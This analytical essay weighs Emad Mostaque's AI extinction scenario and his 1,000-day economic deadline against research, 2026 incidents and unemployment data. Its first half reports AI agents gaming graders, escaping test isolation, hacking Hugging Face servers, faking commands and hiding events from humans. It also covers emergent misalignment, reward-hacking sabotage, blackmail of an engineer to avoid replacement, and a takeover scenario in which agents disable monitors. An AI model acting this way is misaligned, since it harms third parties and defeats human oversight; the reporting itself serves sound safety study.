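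The other story was that an Alibaba model had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency "so it could persist itself". Mostaque said he didn't know whether this was true, but most of it is. *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's technical report on an agent called ROME, says a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team traced it to the agent, which had opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the team's processors for mining, although no prompt had asked for either. The report describes this as a side effect of training the agent to use tools. It doesn't say the agent mined cryptocurrency to keep itself running, which is the part of the story that would have supported Mostaque's scenario.

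He also said, wrongly, that Germany closed its nuclear power plants because the Stuxnet computer worm had turned up in them. The government decided on the closures in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster.

### Hidden personalities

Developers train AI models to be helpful and harmless, but Mostaque thinks the models could still behave otherwise because they contain many personalities. He compared them to graduates with multiple personality disorder who have learned to behave in society. A model can play Hitler or Mother Teresa on request, and he thinks training only hides the characters nobody wants.

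This is plausible given how developers make language models. A model first learns to predict text written by a huge number of people, some of them cruel or dishonest, and only later learns to answer as one helpful assistant. Outside testers have broken through the safeguards of every leading model they have examined closely, so the later training is not reliable.

A small amount of further training can also bring out a bad character. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. On a wider set of questions that they had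 fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. They named this broad misbehavior after narrow training "emergent misalignment".

The intent behind the code seems to matter, because the training did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Without that context, the model may have learned that it was the kind of character who harms people without telling them, and then behaved like that character elsewhere.

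Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found signs of such a character inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they split GPT-4o's internal activity into many separate features and compared them before and after training on bad examples. One feature stood out, which they called a "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Training on a few hundred good examples also restored normal behaviour.

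The bad examples can also be unintentional. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also tried to sabotage the code of an AI safety project 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, presumably because cheating no longer implied that it was a bad character.

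Mostaque is therefore broadly right about hidden personalities, although researchers can now detect some of them and partly reverse the damage. But a villainous persona leads to a different kind of disaster from the one in his main scenario, where the AI kills people as a calculated precaution and needs no malice.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted.

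Its researchers later replayed the situation in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model attacked just as often when they told it the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Yet when they asked it separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so we can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to a situation they believed was real.

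A much larger incident took place at OpenAI the same month. The company had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of very hard hacking exercises, and intended them to work separately and without internet access. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an internal software store and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They broke into dozens of its servers and obtained passwords and some private data (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

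The agents were trying to pass their test. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on their message board were among these 198. The agents soon found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack, and 97 were seeking information about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check transcripts, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

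Another July 2026 study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, suggests how a model might become so focused on its scorer. Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive AI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. The later versions sided with the grader more often, apparently because longer training had made the model give more weight to its score and less to what people wanted.

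A model like this could be dangerous even without a drive to survive, if it found that controlling the grader was the easiest way to get good marks. Many of the OpenAI agents were trying to control the grader. They knew the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical, but one reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." About 7% of the transcripts contained commands the agents had faked. Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was happening, but none did.

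The outside investigators were limited in what they could establish because they had six days and relied on AI agents to read most of the material. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents made mistakes and that one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation". The basic facts are not in doubt, because OpenAI's own account agrees with them.

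The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents and employs two of the outside investigators, has documented 44 cases in which leading developers' agents faked their results, escaped from a test environment or did something their users had not wanted, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

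### How much of the scenario do the incidents support?

The incidents are good evidence that an AI built for one purpose can get into computers where nobody wants it. It's less clear that an AI can already copy itself and survive outside its developer's control. OpenAI does not describe any agent copying the model itself to an outside computer. In simplified tests of the skills needed for this, the best models' success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Models have improved a great deal since.

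OpenAI found that the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer, and that its monitoring system, which it had not switched on for these tests, would have raised the alarm over a day before the break-in. This is only partly reassuring, because companies have the most capable models before the public does and sometimes test them without safeguards to see what they can do. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal", but he thought the models had become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

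Self-preservation doesn't explain the agents' behaviour well. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One coordinator asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath". The agent that set up the main message board was running out of computing budget, so it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task, and the project survived. This is compatible with instrumental convergence, since an AI can lose any number of copies as long as something carries on its goal. But many agents also risked failing their own tasks to help agents with different ones, which is hard to explain if each AI protects its own goal. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began because it had trained its models to work in teams on other tasks.

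The investigators also saw little of the rivalry that Mostaque's scenario depends on. The agents got in each other's way, and some complained that others had ignored their requests to stop. But they mostly shared discoveries freely, and more than 90% of the 533 active on the board during the main attack joined in. This is weak evidence about rival AIs, because about 95% of the agents were copies of one model and the rest came from the same company. AIs from competing companies, with different goals, might behave quite differently.

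In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, says she thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In her scenario, agents secretly keep a group of copies running inside an AI company and disable the systems meant to catch them. They recruit newer, more capable models and gradually gain control of the company's research. By then, governments and armies may depend on the company's AI. She expected agents to be capable of the first part of this scenario within about six months.

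One commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task. This fits the agents' intense focus on the scorer. But an AI that aims only to pass a test has no reason to run a company for years, so Cotra's scenario needs agents with more lasting aims. She acknowledges that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or to play a long game, but thinks they easily could have.

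### From one AI to a swarm

By the time of his debate with Yampolskiy on The INTO THE IMPOSSIBLE Podcast, Mostaque was more worried about swarms of AI agents acting together. He called swarm intelligence the most dangerous and unpredictable path and pointed out that the escaped OpenAI agents had called themselves a swarm. He compared today's AI to bacteria on the way to becoming viruses, because models that anyone can copy may soon replicate and behave in ways nobody foresaw. Yampolskiy thought the comparison made the process sound too slow, because evolution took billions of years, while AIs will soon be designing other AIs.

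A swarm of agents can cause harm even if most of them are reluctant to. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first resumed as if it now had permission. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical", but the others continued without them.

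A swarm of cooperating AIs fits the evidence of 2026 better than a single AI that eliminates its competitors. But if AIs cooperate easily, they have less need to kill people to prevent new AIs, which is one of the reasons Mostaque gives for extinction. They might still kill people to avoid being switched off, or agree among themselves to take what people have. In the debate, Mostaque did not explain how a swarm would get from hacking to killing everyone.

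### What would change his mind?

Keating asked what would lower Mostaque's P(doom). Mostaque replied that he wants to see AIs become more grounded as they grow more capable, perhaps because there is some objective morality for them to discover. He wants them to become calmer and wiser when people leave them alone, and joked that he would like them to become Buddhists. He thinks the past year has shown rather the opposite.

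Something close to this had already happened when researchers let two copies of Claude talk to each other without a task. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) reports that they nearly always turned to philosophy and expressions of gratitude, and often then to spiritual themes with a Buddhist flavour. But in another test in the same document, Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it, so a serene conversation is evidently a poor guide to what a model will do under pressure.

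Yampolskiy goes further, objecting that a system that is friendly today can turn on people later, after it has learned new things or improved itself. On this view, even the fact that an AI meditates now does not prove anything about how it will behave later. That may be too strong, because good behaviour in many different situations is some evidence of how the AI will behave in the next one. The evidence would be stronger if the AI did not know it was being watched, but this is harder to arrange with the newer Claude models because they are suspicious of tests.

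### Why kill everyone?

Nothing in the 2026 incidents suggests that an AI wanted people dead. One agent held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of "huge ethical risks", and another vetoed a fellow agent's plan to email a real researcher from a hacked system. The closest laboratory result comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues, 2025), which put models in a fictional scenario where an executive who planned to replace the AI was trapped in a room without enough oxygen. Most of the models tested cancelled the emergency alert that would have saved him. The researchers called the scenario extremely contrived, and letting one fictional man die is very different from planning the death of eight billion people. But the result does show that concern for human life doesn't always stop today's models from taking an action that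 would kill someone.

Killing everyone is also a strange way to deal with rivals, because it wouldn't stop AIs that already exist. An AI could prevent new ones just by controlling the factories that make advanced chips and the data centres that use them. Until robots can run power stations, mines and chip factories, an AI that killed all the people would soon lose the electricity and spare parts it needs. When Mostaque described the scenario, Shapira called the AI's decision "totally rational" and did not ask why it would prefer killing people to disarming them.

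Mostaque could answer that disarmed people might recover and try again, so killing them would be safer. An AI could also wait until it no longer needed people. Yampolskiy has argued that a superintelligence might embed itself in energy and telephone networks for decades before attacking. But an AI that patient and powerful would have little to fear from people by then. Mostaque did not explain why an AI that could kill everyone would still be weak enough for people to threaten it.

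A more common argument for extinction avoids this difficulty. Bensinger and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that a superintelligence would pursue goals unrelated to human welfare and use up the resources that people need to live. People would die much as animals do when a city replaces a forest. The argument does not require the AI to see people as rivals or fear them, but it does assume that the AI would not care about them at all, since an AI that cared even slightly could keep some alive using very few of its resources. That assumption, too, is so far based on argument.

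If Mostaque's 50% depended on this scenario alone, each of the four steps would need a probability of about 84%, given the ones before it. He has other scenarios in mind, so the steps can be less likely than that. The incidents of 2026 might justify about 84% confidence that an AI will spread where nobody wants it. Evidence that AIs try to preserve themselves is mixed, and the OpenAI agents mostly treated one another as colleagues, not rivals. Mostaque has only an argument that an AI would decide to kill everyone, and it doesn't include a reason why an AI with that much power would still need to.

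## What is supposed to happen within 1,000 days?

Mostaque's thousand-day deadline comes from *The Last Economy*, his book about what happens to work and money once machines can think more cheaply than people. In the introduction, *The Thousand-Day Window*, he calls it "a deadline for meaningful choice", not "a deadline for apocalypse". He thinks people can decide what kind of economy AI will bring until the window closes, and after that they will be stuck with whatever they have.

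He puts the window at roughly 1,000 days and says it could be 800 or 1,200, but not 10,000. He calls this a "professional estimate" based on watching the curves of AI capability, cost and adoption. He does not say what level any curve has to reach, or show how he turned the curves into a number of days. Ugo Bardi, who studies how complex systems collapse, reviewed the book in *Artificial Intelligence* and found no equations or model behind it.

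The prices Mostaque quotes don't explain the 2028 date either. In his first chapter, *The Intelligence Inversion*, he compares an American writer who earned about $35 an hour in early 2023 with GPT-4, which could produce a 750-word draft for about six cents. If the writer needs an hour for the same draft, GPT-4 was already almost 600 times cheaper, more than two years before the book came out. The date must therefore depend on how good AI's work is and how quickly employers adopt it, but he forecasts neither in the chapter.

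Mostaque may have chosen 1,000 days simply because ChatGPT had been out for about that long. The book came out 996 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A few weeks later he told host Nathan Labenz, on The Cognitive Revolution's *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs*, that 1,000 days had passed since ChatGPT and that the world would look "very, very, very different" 1,000 days from then. Looking ahead by the same length of time is a sensible rule of thumb in a fast-moving field, but it can't give a date to within a few months. Mostaque is surest of the order of magnitude, which taken literally means about 300 to 3,000 days, or mid-2026 to late 2033.

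### Has the deadline moved?

Mostaque released the book on 22 August 2025, according to the podcast episode *Intelligence Inversion* (2025). A thousand days from then is 18 May 2028. By 5 December 2026, 470 days had passed and 530 remained, or 330 to 730 if we use his range.

| Date | Figure | Window closes |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025, the book | 1,000 days | 18 May 2028 |
| The same, with his range | 800 to 1,200 days | 31 October 2027 to 4 December 2028 |
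| 28 September 2025, interview with Labenz | 1,000 days | 24 June 2028 |
| 12 November 2025, an episode titled "1,000 days left" | 1,000 days | 8 August 2028 |
| 5 March 2026, an episode on "the next 1,000 days" | 1,000 days | 29 November 2028 |
| 13 April 2026, interview with Keating | about 800 days | 21 June 2028 |

Mostaque's own deadline has hardly moved. Keating's notes to Into the Impossible's *AI Insider CEO* (2026) give it as roughly 800 days, a figure Mostaque had also used on 31 March. A strict count from the book's release would have left 766 days at the time of Keating's episode, so 800 is a fair round number. The Next Big Idea's *How AI Could Change Everything in the Next 1,000 Days* (2026) still used the full 1,000 days more than six months after the book came out. Every date in the table still falls within Mostaque's original range, which is more than a year wide.

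People disagree more about what is supposed to happen by then. Tom Bilyeu, introducing the interview in The Singju Post's *Why GDP & Capitalism Is Obsolete in an AI World* (2025), told his audience that within 1,000 days AI would replace a startling number of workers and make the whole structure of the economy obsolete. Bilyeu was making a forecast, whereas Mostaque's book sets a time limit for decisions. Mostaque added to the confusion with a forecast of his own in the blog post that announced the book, Intelligent Internet's *The Last Economy*: "In the next thousand days or so, intelligence becomes abundant."

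The difference matters because only the forecast can be proved wrong by the deadline. In May 2028 people will be able to check how many people AI has put out of work, but not whether a choice has become impossible. If a country changes course in 2035, we will learn that its window was still open. Until then, Mostaque could maintain that it had closed.

### Four inversions

Mostaque's argument starts from the idea that the main source of wealth has changed three times and is now changing a fourth time. He calls each change an inversion. For thousands of years wealth came from land. From about 1750, steam engines and factories made organised labour more valuable. After the invention of the transistor in 1947, capital became the main source, as machines and then software did the work of thousands of people. Around 2000 capital became less physical. Mostaque contrasts Kodak, which he says had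 170,000 employees in 1998, with Instagram, which had 13 when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars.

He dates the fourth change, the Intelligence Inversion, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Until then, intelligence was a kind of labour that existed only in people's heads. Now it is also a kind of capital, which its owners can copy as often as they like.

After the earlier inversions, people found other kinds of work. Farm workers went into factories, and their descendants went into offices. Mostaque thinks office workers have "nowhere left to pivot" because AI competes with the mind, and because it does not need to eat, sleep or pay rent, a difference he calls the Metabolic Rift. A person has to earn enough to live on, while running an AI only requires paying for electricity and computers.

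Mostaque's history is weaker than his economics. He writes that Ford's River Rouge plant employed 100,000 people in 1930 and 6,000 in 1990, and that the other 94,000 "found no jobs". But American employment more than doubled over those sixty years. Although some of Ford's workers surely never recovered, most people found other work, and Mostaque's own account of the move into offices requires that they did. The precedents therefore support his critics more than him, and his case depends on AI affecting jobs differently from earlier changes.

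### Is there really nowhere to go?

Economists have an old reason to doubt it, called comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draft either 100 contracts or 20 lesson plans, while a person can draft one of either. The AI is better at both, but it could draft five contracts in the time it takes to write one lesson plan, while the person could draft only one. If computing time is scarce, it makes sense to use the AI for contracts and hire the person for lesson plans.

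This guarantees the person some work but not a decent wage. The AI can do an hour of the person's work in three minutes, so if computing time costs $100 an hour, nobody will pay the person more than $5 an hour. If computing time falls to $1 an hour, the limit is five cents. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* makes this point, citing a model by Restrepo in which wages converge on the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker's skills. Mostaque therefore only needs to show that wages will fall below the cost of living, even if people still have useful work to do, and this is where the Metabolic Rift matters.

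Mostaque expects computing to get much cheaper. He told Labenz that building a website with an AI agent cost $20 to $40 and that the price would fall tenfold within a year, then tenfold again. He also said that the best models would need so many chips that few people could use them. That seems to weaken his case, since scarce computing power protects wages. But he thinks most jobs don't need the best models. He compares the models they do need to cooks, who can follow a recipe, and the best models to chefs, who invent one.

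*The Last Economy* leaves little room for jobs that people might prefer a human to do. Mostaque cites an AI song that topped the streaming charts and studies in which patients preferred AI therapists. *What Will Remain for People to Do*, an essay about a world where AI is more productive at every task, is more optimistic. Besides comparative advantage, it identifies two limits on automation, neither of which depends on the price of computing. Customers may prefer a human being, and people may insist that a human make certain moral judgements.

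When Labenz raised caring work, Mostaque conceded much of this. He would not go to a concert played by robots, he likes going to the barber, and he expects nursing and education to change but survive. He still worried about how money would reach the people who do such work. Barbers need customers with incomes, so they will suffer too if most of their customers have lost office jobs.

### How could a person's work be worth less than nothing?

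Mostaque also claims that a person's economic value is negative for a growing majority of mental tasks. He told Labenz that the least intelligent member of any team makes it worse, and that once AIs do most of the work, that member will be a human.

This is a stronger claim than saying AI is cheaper than people. A company won't pay $30 an hour to someone who adds $5 an hour to what it produces, but it would pay $4. If the person adds nothing and takes up $8 an hour of other people's time, the company loses money even if the person works for free. That could happen when a team of fast, accurate AIs has to stop while someone reads its work, misunderstands it and introduces a mistake.

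Most of the evidence in the book is about cost. Mostaque lists a worker's salary, benefits, office space, training and sick days and compares them with an AI's fees. Some of these costs, such as management and office space, would remain even if the worker were unpaid, so they partly support his claim. But he does not measure how much people slow AIs down or how many AI errors they catch. An employer who is legally responsible for the work may also want a person to check it, even if the checking is slow.

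He applies the argument to radiologists, who he says train for 13 years, earn $400,000 and are now less accurate than AI at diagnosing many cancers. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) also uses radiologists as an example, but treats every job as a bundle of tasks. An AI that reads scans better than a radiologist takes over one task, and the radiologist's value then depends on the others. Mostaque's argument holds only if AI is better at the whole bundle, or at least at enough of it that the remaining tasks can't support a salary.

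### The Abundance Trap

Mostaque fears that if AI makes medical advice and education nearly free, the economy will turn this abundance into poverty instead of making people better off. He calls this the Abundance Trap.

Part of the trap is a measurement problem. Labenz gave the example of a patient who replaces a $100 doctor's appointment with a ten-cent AI consultation. Spending on health care falls by $99.90, and gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces for sale, can fall with it even if the patient gets better advice. This isn't very alarming in itself, because the patient still has the $99.90 and will probably spend it on something else.

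The more serious problem is that the doctor has lost $100 of income. If the same happens to lawyers, accountants and designers, the gains go to customers and the AI's owners, while millions of people lose the wages they live on. Mostaque expects the usual remedies to fail. Central banks fight unemployment by cutting interest rates so that companies borrow and hire, but he thinks companies will spend the borrowed money on AI chips.

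He also thinks taxes can't fund a basic income for everyone. By his figures, giving every American adult $16,000 would cost $5 trillion a year, as much as the federal government collects in taxes, and corporations pay only about $900 billion of that. His total is a little high, since $16,000 for each of roughly 270 million adults is $4.3 trillion, but the cost would still be enormous. His comparison with today's taxes is weaker, because if AI makes the economy as productive as he expects, governments could tax far larger profits, provided they can still make the owners pay.

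Autor and Thompson take the same danger seriously without putting a date on it. They argue that if labour were no longer scarce, the result would be what the economist Herbert Simon ironically called "intolerable abundance", which would threaten social organisation, the distribution of income and the stability of democracy. They recommend precautions that could be worth having whether or not labour stops being scarce. This avoids the main weakness of a deadline, which is that people may stop listening once it passes without disaster.

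### The three futures

In a later chapter, *The Three Futures*, Mostaque argues that the old economy can settle into only three stable forms.

He expects **Digital Feudalism** if nobody acts. By 2030, he predicts, a handful of corporations will own the AI models that run civilisation. He describes five "digital duchies" but names only four owners: Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Everyone else would live on a basic income that is "just enough to keep you housed, fed, and subscribed". He thinks most people will find this pleasant, because the companies will tailor entertainment to them so well that they won't notice their loss of freedom.

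In **the Great Fragmentation**, each government fears that whoever builds AGI first will win forever, so it keeps its research secret and cuts itself off from rivals. By 2028 the American, Chinese and European internets have separated, and the world is in a new cold war.

In **Human Symbiosis**, the future he wants, everybody has a personal AI agent that works for them, people share AI as a common resource, and a new kind of money supports the system. He thinks the vast majority of possible timelines end in one of the other two futures.

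Digital Feudalism is hard to reconcile with what he told Labenz. If no government can pay for a basic income, it is unclear who would send the monthly payments. The corporations might, to keep their customers and prevent unrest, but then they would be giving people money to spend on their own products. Without the payments, this future would be much poorer and probably less stable than the one he describes.

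In *Notes on Digital Feudalism*, Pesce expects the future to be a mixture, and he finds some good in the feudal part. Cheap living and unemployment benefits have supported artists in cities such as Berlin and London, and a basic income might support artists everywhere, along with people who want to spend their lives caring for others. A country could, for example, have its own national AI, a few dominant companies and a generous welfare state. Mostaque would reply that mixtures don't last, but he gives little argument for this.

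Bardi criticizes the third future. Mostaque models it on the biologist Lynn Margulis's account of how complex cells arose, in which bacteria moved into other cells and became mitochondria, the parts that supply energy. Bardi points out that the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and can no longer live alone, and asks "which one of us is the mitochondrion?" The comparison shows that two very different things can come to depend on each other, but one could still be the other's captive.

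### Physical limits

Bardi mainly objects that Mostaque treats intelligence as if it removed material scarcity and ignores AI's need for energy, copper, lithium and cooling water. These limits could delay the deadline even if they never stopped AI altogether.

Mostaque had given a partial answer to Labenz. He agreed that factories and spare parts hold back robots, but argued that office work is different because the computers already exist and companies only have to connect AI to their systems. Labenz worked out that a full laptop battery, enough to run a small model for a couple of hours, holds less than two cents' worth of electricity. This answer is good for simple office tasks but less convincing for plumbing, or for the largest models, which Mostaque expected to run on 72 or more chips at once.

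Bardi also considers it impossible that a modern chip uses "trillions of times" less energy per logical operation than a human brain, as the book claims. The brain spends about ten femtojoules (10⁻¹⁴ joules) each time a signal crosses a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. A trillionth of that is 10⁻²⁶ joules, far below the Landauer limit of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information at room temperature.

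Bardi is right if a logical operation means one signal between nerve cells, but Mostaque's claim is roughly correct if it means a sum someone does in their head. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so ten seconds of mental arithmetic uses about 200 joules, while a modern AI chip needs around a trillionth of a joule for one calculation. This doesn't make chips trillions of times more efficient at thinking, because people do much more than arithmetic and an AI needs a huge number of calculations to write a sentence.

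Powis (2026) examines the limits of AI more systematically in *Return from Erewhon*, though his abstract does not mention Mostaque. Powis, a climate scientist at the Institute for New Economic Thinking in Oxford, spent two years working out what would have to be true for AI to change everything. He does not deny that AI could be transformative, but he expects some things to remain beyond even an arbitrarily advanced AI. He also considers how people could still contribute once machines do the knowledge work.

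Powis complains that public conversations about AI end in either catastrophe or salvation, and that both stories give people a reason to do nothing. Mostaque told Shapira much the same story of doom or utopia, but he concludes that people must act at once. He would be more persuasive if he listed the conditions his deadline depends on, as Powis attempts to do. AI would have to become good enough at most office work, employers would have to adopt it quickly, and displaced workers would have to be unable to earn a living any other way. All of this would have to happen by about 2028, and the result would have to be permanent.

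### Why would it be too late?

Mostaque's forecast of unemployment comes with a deadline because he thinks the change will be permanent. He compares it to heating a pot of water on a stove. You can turn down the heat before the water boils, but afterwards it becomes steam whatever you do. He also compares the economy to a supercooled liquid that suddenly freezes into a crystal.

The supercooled liquid is a better example than boiling, because steam turns back into water when it cools. Pure water can stay liquid well below 0 °C, but once it freezes it won't melt until it warms to 0 °C again, so undoing the last small change is not enough to melt it. An economy might behave like this, but Mostaque would have to show that it does. Bardi calls such terms "wallpaper" and thinks a complex system under stress is more likely to overshoot and collapse than to settle into one of three states. That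 would also be bad, but it would not mean that it was too late to choose between Mostaque's futures.

Mostaque does describe some real mechanisms. A company with more users collects more data, which improves its AI and attracts still more users. Countries that cut themselves off grow more suspicious of one another, which gives them more reason to stay isolated. He also told Labenz that AI is "not gonna get dumber ever" once it is more capable than people.

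The last of these is probably true, but a technology can change owners even if it is here to stay. Britain nationalised its electricity industry in the 1940s and privatised it again around 1990. Governments could likewise break up AI companies, tax them or take them over in 2035, if they still had the power to do so.

The strength of the first mechanism depends on whether larger models will keep improving, a question Mostaque left open. He told Labenz he expected progress from ever larger models to level off and the cost of intelligence to fall towards zero. In that case, rivals could run good models on cheap computers, and a few corporations would struggle to keep everyone dependent on them. Digital Feudalism is much more plausible if bigger models keep getting better, because the companies with the most chips could then stop selling access to their best AI and use it to compete with everybody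 else.

His plan for reaching Human Symbiosis also conflicts with the idea of a single deadline. He wants cities, companies or online networks to adopt the new system first and do so well that others copy them, as the Renaissance spread from Florence. "A phase transition does not happen everywhere at once," he writes. If a successful example can win over people who live under a different system, that system was not permanent. He could answer that the first examples must exist before the deadline, but he does not explain why nobody could start one in 2029.

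Earlier technological revolutions are another reason for doubt. According to the economist Carlota Perez, they tend to begin with an "installation" period of speculation and rising inequality, which often ends in a crash. A "deployment" period follows, and societies write many of the new rules only after the first period has ended. In the book's *Bibliography*, Mostaque says the Intelligence Inversion breaks this pattern and merges the two periods into "a single, permanent transition". If he is wrong about that, the best time to choose may come after 2028.

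A better argument for permanence starts from his passing remark that owners of capital used to need workers and soon won't. Workers have won higher wages and the vote partly because they could strike, and because governments needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. If machines filled all these roles, people without property might lose the power to demand change, even in a democracy. But they would lose it gradually, at different times in different countries, and most of them will still have a vote in May 2028.

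## Are jobs and AI capabilities keeping to his schedule?

In the April interview, Mostaque also made forecasts that can be checked against official statistics, whereas nobody will be able to check in May 2028 whether it has become too late to choose. Shapira asked him whether US unemployment would "massively spike" within two years, and he said yes. Shapira then looked up the latest rate, 4.4% for February 2026, and asked whether they would both go on record that it would be at least 6.4% by April 2028. Mostaque agreed, and added at least another five points for young graduates.

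He also forecast that within a year or two, AI will do any job that needs only a keyboard, video and a mouse better than a person can, for about $10 a month. That puts the deadline between April 2027 and April 2028. He expects robots to follow, at about $1.50 an hour. Mostaque thinks engineers have nearly solved how to control them, so only the supply of parts holds them back. A robot that worked 20 hours a day for three years would put in about 22,000 hours, so his price comes to roughly $33,000 for the machine, its electricity and its repairs. He gave no date for the robots beyond "a few years", so this forecast will be hard to check.

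Mostaque also hedged on jobs. Shapira guessed that total US unemployment would reach 13% and asked for his estimate, but he wouldn't give one. He said the US government "will roll out everything" to prevent that under Donald Trump, whose term covers the whole forecast period, and that Europe might fare worse. A little later he said only that unemployment "probably" will go up. But he had agreed to 6.4% a few minutes earlier without mentioning the government, and his hedge was a reply to the 13% figure, so it would be a poor excuse if unemployment is still at 4% in April 2028.

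### Earlier forecasts

Mostaque has made forecasts like this before. In July 2023, when he was running Stability AI, he told UBS analysts that most of India's outsourced coders would lose their jobs within a year or two, CNBC reported. That summer he also said on *Moonshots*, a podcast hosted by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, that there would be no programmers in five years.

The forecast about India was wrong. The country's technology industry employed about 5.8 million people in early 2025, more than in 2023, according to its trade association, Nasscom. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest outsourcing company, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, but that was only 2% of its staff. Not everyone in the industry writes code, but if most of the coders had lost their jobs, total employment would have fallen.

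The forecast about programmers in general runs until the summer of 2028. Taken literally, it will almost certainly fail, since it requires there to be no programmers at all. A looser version, that people will stop writing code themselves, is doing better. Mostaque told Shapira that his own engineers don't want any more colleagues, because they have an agent that runs indefinitely and builds everything. ADP Research, part of a large American payroll company, has reported that employment of young workers in software development has fallen substantially. However, it also found that the United States already had fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. AI could do little of a developer's job then, so something else must have started the decline.

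Shapira also made a forecast that failed. After trying GPT-4 in 2023, he predicted that unemployment would rise by at least two points within a year or two. It rose by less than one point, and he lost $200 on the prediction. In April he said he would "double down", and the 6.4% is the same two-point rise with a new deadline. Both men seem to have been right that AI would become good at office work but wrong about how soon employers would need fewer people.

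### What has happened to unemployment?

Unemployment has fallen since the interview, to 4% in November, the latest figure. The starting figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' official monthly report, *The Employment Situation* (2026), and the November figure from *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Quartz (2026) and *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) give the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's estimates for graduates aged 22 to 27.

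| Unemployment rate | Before the forecast | Latest | Forecast for April 2028 | Rise needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US workers | 4.4% (February 2026) | 4.0% (November 2026) | at least 6.4% | 2.4 points |
| Recent graduates | 5.7% (first quarter of 2026) | 5.2% (third quarter of 2026) | at least 11.4% | 6.2 points |

The target is 11.4% if Mostaque meant five points above the general rate, or 10.7% if he meant five points above the graduate rate at the time.

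When Mostaque made his forecast, it required unemployment to rise by two percentage points in the 26 months after February 2026. It now requires a rise of 2.4 points in 17 months, which is almost twice as fast. With a labour force of about 170 million, that means roughly four million more people out of work. The required rise is larger than the one around the recession of 2001, when the rate rose by about two points in 17 months, but smaller than the one in the financial crisis of 2008, when it rose by more than four.

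The 4.0% unemployment rate makes the job market look healthier than it is. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The rate still fell because 178,000 people left the labour force, and people who aren't looking for work don't count as unemployed. Dean Baker, an economist quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), points out that with almost no net immigration, the country needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady.

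AI could be pushing people out of the labour force, where the unemployment rate misses them. Rainey reports that the labour force shrank by a million over the year. Counting all of them as unemployed would raise the rate to about 4.6%, still well below 6.4%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025) first gave the same rate for November 2025, so even by this count unemployment has not risen in a year.

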